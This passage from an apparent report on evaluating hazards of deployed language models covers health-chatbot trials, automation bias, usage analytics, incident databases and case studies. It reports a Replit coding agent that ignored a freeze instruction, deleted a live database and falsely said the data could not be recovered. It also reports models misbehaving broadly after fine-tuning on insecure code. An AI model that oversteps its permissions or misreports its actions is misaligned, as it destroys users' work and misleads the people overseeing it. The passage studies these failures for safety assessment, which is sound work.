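In the cases so far, the training data were harmless and the model lost some of its earlier safety behaviour. Narrow training on deliberately bad data can also make a model misbehave outside the subject of that training. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. As Fraser and colleagues recount, the model then also misbehaved in response to queries unrelated to programming. Later experiments found that training on bad medical or financial advice can have a similar effect.

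Testers usually look for hazards in the field they are working on. If a bank fine-tunes a model on financial advice, its staff will test the model's financial advice. They might not think to ask it about medicines or personal relationships, even though customers can ask about these too.

The researchers made the data bad on purpose, so these experiments show that the effect is possible, but not how often it happens when a company trains a model on real records with some mistakes.

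Paramkusham provides a little evidence on less extreme flaws. In half of his runs, he altered about 60% of the training examples, for instance by inserting misleading statements. The changes made no consistent difference to truthfulness or refusals. But most of the altered examples still had correct answers, so the models were mainly learning to answer correctly despite a distraction, which differs from learning from thousands of examples of bad advice. Most real company data probably fall between these two cases, and that range is still largely untested.

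### Tests of health chatbots

Testing a finished product, including the model's instructions and safeguards, can reveal failures that testing the model alone would miss. The choice of questions matters just as much. A *BMJ Open* study of five chatbots used adversarial questions, which are deliberately difficult or misleading. Such questions are useful for finding hazards, but patients mostly ask other things, so the results don't measure the error rate in everyday use. The study also tested models from February 2025, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

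In a 2026 test of triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, OpenAI's consumer health product ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to press reports. This error is serious because someone who should go to hospital at once may stay at home. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people with worrying symptoms will foreseeably ask it whether they need to see a doctor.

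The 52% error rate applies only to emergencies. If 1 in 100 people who asked about symptoms were having an emergency, and the error rate were the same as in the test, about 1 in 200 answers would understate an emergency. A hospital would also want to know how often the chatbot rates minor problems as too urgent. A chatbot that sent everybody to the emergency department would never rate an emergency too low, but it would crowd the department with people who have minor illnesses such as colds. A fair comparison between two products, or between a chatbot and a telephone helpline, needs both error rates on the same cases.

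OpenAI revised the product in July 2026, so a result for the January version may no longer hold. Testers would have to run the same cases again to find out whether the product now does better or worse. The harm would also depend on how patients describe their symptoms and whether they follow the advice. Testers can't learn this from the chatbot's answers alone, but researchers at Oxford have studied it in a trial with lay users.

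## Experiments with people who use the models

A chatbot can answer a complete question correctly and still fail a patient who leaves out a symptom or misreads the reply. To find such hazards, researchers have to watch people use the model. They usually assign people at random to groups that get different kinds of help, so that the groups are otherwise alike.

### Lay people with a health chatbot

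*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a next step and named the conditions that informed their choice.

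One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. People in a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

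| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right next step when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the models alone averaged 94.9%. Overall, 43.0% of participants' answers gave the right next step, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The control group did about as well on next steps and better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right. The trial shows that people got no benefit from a model that could do most of the task by itself, but it isn't evidence that chatbots led people to worse next steps than a search engine would have.

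The scoring may explain part of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But the scoring can't explain the gap in next steps, where GPT-4o alone also did much better than the people using it.

The middle column of the table shows that information was lost at two points. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. When the model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly able to tell the good suggestions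 from the bad ones.

Two participants given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain that can quickly kill), both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a single pair of conversations can't prove that the missing detail made the difference. But sudden onset is an important warning sign, and a doctor would have asked about it. Bean told the US broadcaster NPR that "people don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, carried by the radio station KIOS).

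A test of the model alone would miss this hazard because the tester would give the model the whole scenario, including the sudden onset. In the triage test of ChatGPT Health, for example, researchers presented the cases themselves. Once a trial has revealed the problem, testers can easily look for it by deleting one important fact at a time from their scenarios and checking whether the model asks for it.

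Bean and colleagues also tried two substitutes for human participants. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and found that a model could score over 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario. They then had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results were far too uniform: in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right next step or none did. They also struggled to name a condition in different scenarios than real people did.

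According to the NPR report carried by KIOS, OpenAI objected that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. This objection is serious because the trial ran from August to October 2024. A newer model that asks about onset and gives one clear recommendation could plausibly reduce both losses. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users will also do better. Anyone could settle this by giving the same scenarios to lay people with a current model.

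The scenarios were also artificial. Participants earned £2.25 and were not in pain or afraid. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache knows when it began without having to find it in a text, but may be too ill to type a careful message.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how researchers in Pakistan tested whether physicians would spot errors in a model's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians received unaltered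 recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

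The average understates the effect of a single bad recommendation, because half of the advice in the "flawed" group was sound. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered performance by about 28 points per case.

The trial can't show whether doctors would be better off without the model, since both groups had it. Suppose a correct recommendation raises a doctor's score by *g* points compared with having no model, a wrong one lowers it by *d* points compared with a correct one, and a share *e* of recommendations is wrong. The average effect of the model is then

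*g* − *e* × *d*.

With *d* = 28 and an assumed gain of 5 points, the model helps on average as long as fewer than about 18% of its recommendations are wrong. With a gain of 1 point, the limit is under 4%. The gain may well be small. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning and a later one that found a modest improvement. Averaging also gives all mistakes equal weight, but a hospital would care much more about a missed heart attack than a missed cold.

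An older kind of experiment suggests that experience protects doctors only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and no language model was involved, but a hospital could easily create the same conditions by running a successful pilot.

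The problem remains with newer models if their advice is sometimes wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

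The traffic light is promising, but it depends on the other models detecting the error. If a discharge letter omits an allergy because the hospital's software never searched the allergy database, three models checking the letter against the same incomplete record would probably all approve it.

There is also some evidence that people don't rely heavily on the models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, checked whether doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't just copying the chatbot, but the trial didn't test whether they would catch a serious mistake.

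### A decision aid in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have completed three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinical officers' notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to read and acknowledge it.

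*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from a random sample. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 6 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits).

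OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and helped analyse and report the results. Nearly all the authors work for OpenAI or Penda. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which reduces the risk of bias. But rating care from notes may still favour the tool, because AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict.

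The study is more useful for what it shows about fitting a tool into clinicians' workflow. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically when the clinician leaves an important field in the record. Penda had considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

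Some hazards appeared only after the launch. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its replies slowed so much that advice arrived too late. Penda's staff had not seen this in testing and discovered it by watching clinicians at work. They then rewrote the software so that replies took less than three seconds on average.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool left about as many red warnings unresolved as the other group's notes would have triggered. Diagnostic and treatment errors fell by only 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each person how often they left warnings unresolved. The reductions grew to 16% and 13%, the figures in the main results. Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also improved the tool's prompts and speed by then, so the study can't separate these causes.

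One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during that first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts weren't yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In a test of the model alone, those alerts would have counted as a success.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The global health charity PATH sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation paid for it, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool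 and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool again improved the notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and rejected it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was justified in just 28.4% of cases. Unlike the physicians in Pakistan, who had trusted bad advice too much, these clinicians often neglected good advice. A hospital that warns its staff to distrust the software so that they don't follow bad advice could easily lead them to neglect more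 good advice.

### Programmers and insecure code

Early experiments on programming gave different results on how much an assistant harms code security. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only about 10% more security bugs among people who wrote C with an assistant, as summarised in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). Both studies predate current models by several generations, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

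In a more recent experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. The tasks involved security APIs, which are ready-made components for jobs such as encrypting data. With Copilot, the developers more often produced code that worked, especially on the harder tasks. But none produced a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot. They knew the researchers would assess security, yet only a few considered it when they used Copilot, and many didn't realise their finished code was insecure.

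A software firm should therefore look for insecure code that reaches customers because an assistant got it working, even though the assistant may not have added any security mistakes of its own. Without the assistant, some of that code would have failed to run and never been released. A program without a login check still runs, so the programmer has no error message to investigate. When developers asked Copilot about security, it sometimes suggested safer code, but it didn't reliably find every kind of mistake.

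In these experiments, people worked on set tasks with an assistant's help. The results may not carry over to coding agents, which leave the programmer with much more code to review and less reason to read it.

### Savers who receive investment advice

Experiments on financial advice have also begun to appear. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each person then saw one of two fixed recommendations written by an AI system, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choice. The researchers assigned the recommendations at random rather than tailoring them to each person.

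Even so, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen, typically by about half of the suggested change. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For instance, if the aggressive recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into shares, the people who saw it would have ended up with about 15 points more in shares than the other group. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

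The advice changed how much risk people took but had no measurable effect on their expected return per unit of risk, so neither recommendation was clearly bad in itself. The hazard is that someone about to retire may receive the aggressive one.

Savers may not notice such a mismatch. In a laboratory study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better decisions with an adviser that took their preferences into account, provided it had accurate information about them. But they couldn't tell this adviser from one that gave generic advice. As in the Oxford trial, the results depended heavily on what the model had learned about the person, and people judged them poorly.

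People's own wording affects the advice too. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) asked a representative sample to write their own requests for help with spending and investing, then simulated the lifetime effects of following the answers. The model recommended larger shareholdings to men than to women. Swapping the gender labels on otherwise identical requests showed that about a third of this gap came from the model treating men and women differently, and the rest from differences in what they wrote. A tester who wrote all the requests could have found the different treatment but would have missed the effect of those differences in writing.

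People may follow financial advice more readily when investing hypothetical money than when risking their own savings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one way to get closer to real behaviour. After participants in the US, UK and India invest a hypothetical sum, the researchers offer them a consultation with a professional adviser about applying the same strategy to their real finances.

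### Rare harms and unstaged uses

Experiments of this size work well for detecting over-trust, missing information and misread advice because these problems affect a large share of users. The trial in Pakistan needed only 22 physicians in each group to detect its effect. Rare injuries are much harder to detect. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a researcher on the later Penda trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people.

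Agweyu and colleagues found no serious adverse events caused by the tool among about 4,700 patients in the group that had it. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean roughly 250 seriously harmed patients. Nothing suggests that the tool harms close to that many, but the trial is too small to rule it out. The researchers also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, for whom a mistake could be especially dangerous.

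Asking patients how they feel can't fully make up for this. In the earlier Penda study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Presumably many of the first group had wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied to get one. A clinic that relied on dissatisfied patients to reveal bad prescriptions would miss many of those prescriptions.

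Experiments also cover only the tasks that someone has thought to test. The researchers told the Oxford participants that they were dealing with a medical problem. Someone with a food allergy who asks a chatbot for a recipe may not think of it as a medical question, and the ten scenarios do not show what happens in that case.

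## Records of deployed systems: usage data, incidents and case reports

A deployed system's records can reveal tasks that nobody thought to test. Some records count ordinary use, and others describe cases where something went wrong.

### How developers find out what people do with a model

Model developers hold far more conversations than their staff could read, and users would object if staff tried. Anthropic therefore built a system in which language models do the reading and staff see only descriptions of groups of conversations. It described the system in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from such summaries, sets out the main steps:

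1. A model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and removes the small ones, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A model summarises each remaining cluster.
4. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

Clustering helps identify hazards because analysts don't have to name the uses in advance. If thousands of people started asking Claude to check their insulin doses, a cluster about insulin could appear even if no analyst had thought to look for one.

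Removing small clusters makes rare uses hard to see. In a sample of a million conversations, a use has to make up at least 1 in 20,000 to reach a threshold of 50 conversations. A use half as common would produce only 25, so it would disappear or blend into a broader cluster. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, that use would still occur 2,500 times a week. Anthropic can't simply drop the threshold, because it protects users. *Clio* acknowledges that even with all the safeguards in place, personal details could get through several stages if the safeguards fail in similar ways.

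Earlier reports sampled conversations from a single week, but Anthropic (2026) explained in June that it now samples some every day. At weekends, users ask for fewer business letters and slide decks and more medical and investment advice. A company that tested its product only on weekday traffic would see too few of the medical and investment questions people ask when many clinics and advisers' offices are closed.

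OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed list of topics instead of clusters. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers never read the messages, but checked the classifier against human judgements on a public set of conversations.

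A fixed list of topics makes it easy to compare months, but some uses don't fit any topic on it. This list has no topic for finance, so questions about pensions are spread across topics such as "specific info" and "how-to advice". It also separates recipes from health, so a request for a cake recipe from someone with a nut allergy would probably count under cooking.

### Shares of health, finance and programming

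The most recent figures come from several studies that counted different things. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports healthcare's share of ChatGPT use. For programming, the news site The Decoder reported on Anthropic's study of Claude in February 2026. Two studies from outside the companies add figures for finance. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed participants' conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is separate from the OpenAI study of the same name, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

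| Source | What it counted | Health | Finance | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | All ChatGPT messages | Over 5% | – | – |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages on consumer plans, 2024–25 | – | – | 4.2% |
| The Decoder | Use of Claude.ai, February 2026 | – | – | 35% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Main output of conversations in Claude's chat and its office agent, Cowork | – | – | About 17%, including other technical work |
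| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Participants' ChatGPT conversations | 10.1% | 9.4% | – |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Personal ChatGPT conversations | – | India 17.7%, Brazil 11.6%, Nigeria 3.3% (includes earning money) | – |

The February study classified tasks and the June study classified outputs, such as a script or an explanation, so the lower June figure doesn't show that programming with Claude halved between the two. Anthropic (2026) also drew the February figure from a single week, 5 to 12 February. By then, programming was already moving out of the chat window and into Claude Code and other software connected directly to the model.

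ChatGPT shows a similar shift. Technical help fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to code editors and agents. Risk can therefore grow even as the share of technical help in chat falls, because agents can change files and databases that a chatbot cannot. People may also supervise agents less closely. When Claude writes a blog post in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of messages, but in Claude Code the median session has a single human prompt, which gives the user fewer chances to notice that the work is going wrong.

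Even a small share of users can be a large number of people. In January, OpenAI said more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare. If 1 in 10,000 of them received a dangerous answer, that would be 4,000 people a day. When OpenAI released the revised health product in July, its figure was more than 300 million people a week, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. Both figures are OpenAI's own counts and depend on what it classifies as a health question.

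The country figures show that a global average is a poor guide to a particular market. Finance and earning money are more than five times as common in the Indian conversations as in the Nigerian ones. Uses also change over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that conversations with GPT-4o were 52% less likely to be about programming and 33% more likely to be about health than those with the older GPT-3.5. A developer that based its tests on the earlier mix would have tested too few health questions.

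OpenAI (2026) reports that health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work tasks in early 2026. Some of that growth may come from clinicians using tools their hospital has not approved.

### What usage data leave out

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which has figures up to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals usually manage. It leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. It therefore excludes the hospital workspace on sale in 2026 and the scribes that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

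Chatterji and colleagues also excluded users who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but people may be especially likely to delete a conversation about a suspected pregnancy or a large debt. If so, the study undercounts sensitive uses.

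Anthropic analyses some use of Claude through other firms' software, but only when that software sends requests directly to Anthropic. If a hospital's supplier reaches Claude through another company's cloud service, Anthropic's sample excludes those requests. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer normally has no record of how they use it.

A direct request may not reveal much either. Anthropic's system could classify a request for a discharge letter as medical writing, but the conversation would not show that the patient's record had arrived without its allergy data.

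Researchers outside the companies can examine answers more closely if users agree to share their conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) studies real conversations from four countries in the Global South, from December 2022 to February 2026. It separates requests for general information from questions about a person's own symptoms or test results, where a wrong answer is more likely to affect what someone does next. But a conversation alone rarely shows whether the person followed the advice or what happened to them, so someone has to trace a harm back to the model to find out.

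### A collection of incidents

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a hazard taxonomy from reported failures. They work at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database (a public archive of reports about AI failures), social media and major news websites. They kept a case only if it involved a text-based system, credible evidence showed it had happened, and at least a large part of the conversation was public. Only 68 cases met these conditions.

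They sorted the failures into ten categories of hazard, and a single incident could belong to several:

- misinformation and fabrication, in more than a third of incidents
- interaction disconnect, meaning replies that don't fit the conversation, in about a tenth
- operational disruption, in which a user gets the system to break its instructions, also in about a tenth
- unsettling interaction
- brand-damaging conduct
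- criminal conduct
- violence and toxicity
- bias and discrimination
- privacy violation
- misguidance of vulnerable people, such as missing signs that a user is in danger

Each of the last seven was less common than any of the first three. Operational disruption tended to have more serious consequences than interaction disconnect. For example, a chatbot that promises free products can cost a company money, whereas an angry customer may forget an irrelevant reply.

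Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. They conclude that the limitations of language models are the main source of risk for companies that use them. That may be right for chatbots, but the evidence is biased towards this explanation, because a public transcript shows the wrong answer and not the missing database connection or the manager who skipped a test. Investigators who could see only the discharge letter would probably also blame the model for the missing allergy.

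In this collection, the researchers also counted only harm to the company that deployed the system, and classified each incident by its most serious consequence for that company. That consequence was damage to reputation in 87% of incidents, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. Under this scheme, a patient's injury would count mainly through the bad publicity or lawsuit it caused. The company made no change to its system in 69% of incidents, fixed it in 19%, and shut it down completely in 12%.

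The researchers then tested whether existing filters would have caught the 68 conversations. OpenAI's moderation service caught 8, with no false alarms on corrected versions of the same conversations. LLM Guard caught 52, but had a false positive rate of 40%. GPT-4o caught 61, with a false positive rate of about 8%, when the researchers gave it their ten categories. They had derived those categories from the same incidents and used GPT-4o to draft the corrected versions, so a company whose chatbot fails in a new way should expect worse results.

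### Why public reports give a distorted picture

An incident reaches a public collection only if someone notices it, links it to an AI system and publishes enough evidence. If hazard *i* causes *nᵢ* incidents and a fraction *qᵢ* of them become public, its share of the collection is

*nᵢqᵢ* / (*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + …).

The share of incidents that become public can affect the counts in a collection more than how often the incidents occur. Suppose a shop's chatbot swears at 100 customers, and 20 of them post a screenshot. Tools that draft hospital letters leave out an allergy 1,000 times, but only two cases become public, because most patients never learn of the omission and hospitals keep records confidential. The collection would then contain ten times as many incidents of swearing as missing allergies, although missing allergies were actually ten times as common.

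Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say it probably helps explain why reputational damage is so prominent. Incidents that reach the newspapers are bad for a company's reputation almost by definition. They also advise against treating 68 examples as a quantitative benchmark. A category at 10% contains about seven incidents, so a handful of new reports could change how the categories rank.

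Famous companies probably attract more reports than obscure ones, and people share funny failures more widely than dull ones. Requiring a transcript also excludes many agents' mistakes, since an agent may do damage in a database without writing anything memorable. Legal duties to report serious incidents could reduce some of these distortions, but only for failures that somebody has noticed.

Incident collections are much better at showing that a hazard is real than at showing how common it is. A single well-documented case is enough reason to add a hazard to a hospital's list, but the absence of cases is weak evidence for leaving one out, especially if victims could not have known what went wrong.

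### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors describe treating a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. His blood test seemed to show too much chloride, one of the two components of table salt. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

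The chloride reading was misleading because bromide, a related chemical, can register as chloride on the test. With advice from poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that he had bromism, or bromide poisoning. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of salt and noticed that the literature discussed cutting down on sodium but not chloride. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. He left hospital after three weeks and was still well two weeks later.

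The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so the exact answer he received is unknown. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, though the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. From the dates, they inferred that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes his account plausible, though their wording may have differed from his. The report appeared in August 2025, and OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

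It was foreseeable that a chemical substitution suitable for one purpose can be dangerous for another, even though an analyst probably wouldn't have listed "someone seasons food with sodium bromide" in advance. Bromism had become rare after US regulators phased out bromide in medicines between 1975 and 1989. A tester could write fifty questions about replacing one substance with another, leave out the purpose, and check whether the replies include a question about it or a warning against eating the substitute. Similarly, in the Oxford trial, users left out symptoms and the model's replies didn't always include questions about them.

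Usage data would probably not have revealed the case either. If the man asked only what can replace chloride, a classifier would label it a chemistry question. The harm developed over months at home, and only the hospital could connect it to the conversation.

### The coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with an agent from the software firm Replit and posting about it daily on X. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

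When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent's output acknowledged the deletion but stated that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by live applications, and would add a mode in which users could plan changes without the agent carrying them out.

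This account is stronger than the bromide case in one respect, because Lemkin published parts of the agent's output and the company confirmed the main event. But it explains less about why the event happened. The agent gave reasons for its actions, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is generated like the rest of its output and may not describe the actual cause.

An advance analysis should have found this hazard. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, deleting live data would be an obvious unsafe action to list for any agent with write access. The analyst would then see that the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation and that nothing in the software enforced it. The remedy was available before the accident, since software engineers ordinarily separate development from live data.

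The false statement about recovery is easier to miss than the deletion. An analyst might list the deletion as a hazard and assume backups would limit the harm, without considering that the same agent could persuade the user not to try them. The user needs a way to check for backups that doesn't depend on the agent.

### A refund that did not exist

A well-documented case about money comes from an airline. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline did not give such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and was refused. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline responsible and ordered it to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages,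 plus interest and fees.

The tribunal described the sequence of events clearly but noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. Le Jeune and colleagues cite the case among the legal consequences of language model failures, but the chatbot may not have been a language model, so the case is better evidence about the hazard than about language models.

A bank's chatbot could easily make the same mistake about the charge for repaying a mortgage early. The customer would act on the answer and discover the mistake only when the bank demanded the money. The company could easily have identified this hazard in advance, because it had a written policy to compare with the chatbot's answers. The case provides little evidence about more specialised work, such as investment research or money-laundering checks, where the correct answer may be disputed or take months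 to emerge.

### When many firms make the same mistake

Some hazards become visible only when many people use the same model at once. Anthropic found that on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If Claude misread a new tax rule, each person would see what looked like an ordinary wrong answer, but many people could file the same mistake within two days, before any of them heard from the tax authority.

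In financial markets, one firm's mistake can also make another's worse. Suppose 20 funds use agents to read company filings, and each agent has a 5% chance of misreading a particular kind of footnote as a sign of hidden debt. On average, one fund misreads each filing that contains such a footnote. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least ten funds misread the same filing is about 1 in 90 million. If all the agents use the same model and always err together, the chance is 1 in 20. All 20 funds may then sell the same shares on the same morning and drive the price down.

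Real cases would fall somewhere between these extremes. If *N* firms each have an error rate of *p*, and the correlation between any two firms' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the number of firms in error is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

In this example, the average number of firms that make the mistake is one, whatever the correlation. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely the number varies, rises from about 1.0 with no correlation to 2.5 with a correlation of 0.3 and 4.4 with perfect correlation. A fund that tests its own agent learns only *p*. Even with an excellent error rate and a complete list of its own hazards, it could still not know how many competitors would make the same mistake.

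Funds can lower the correlation by using different models, instructions and data, or by having analysts check the results independently. Switching suppliers may achieve little if both build on the same model.

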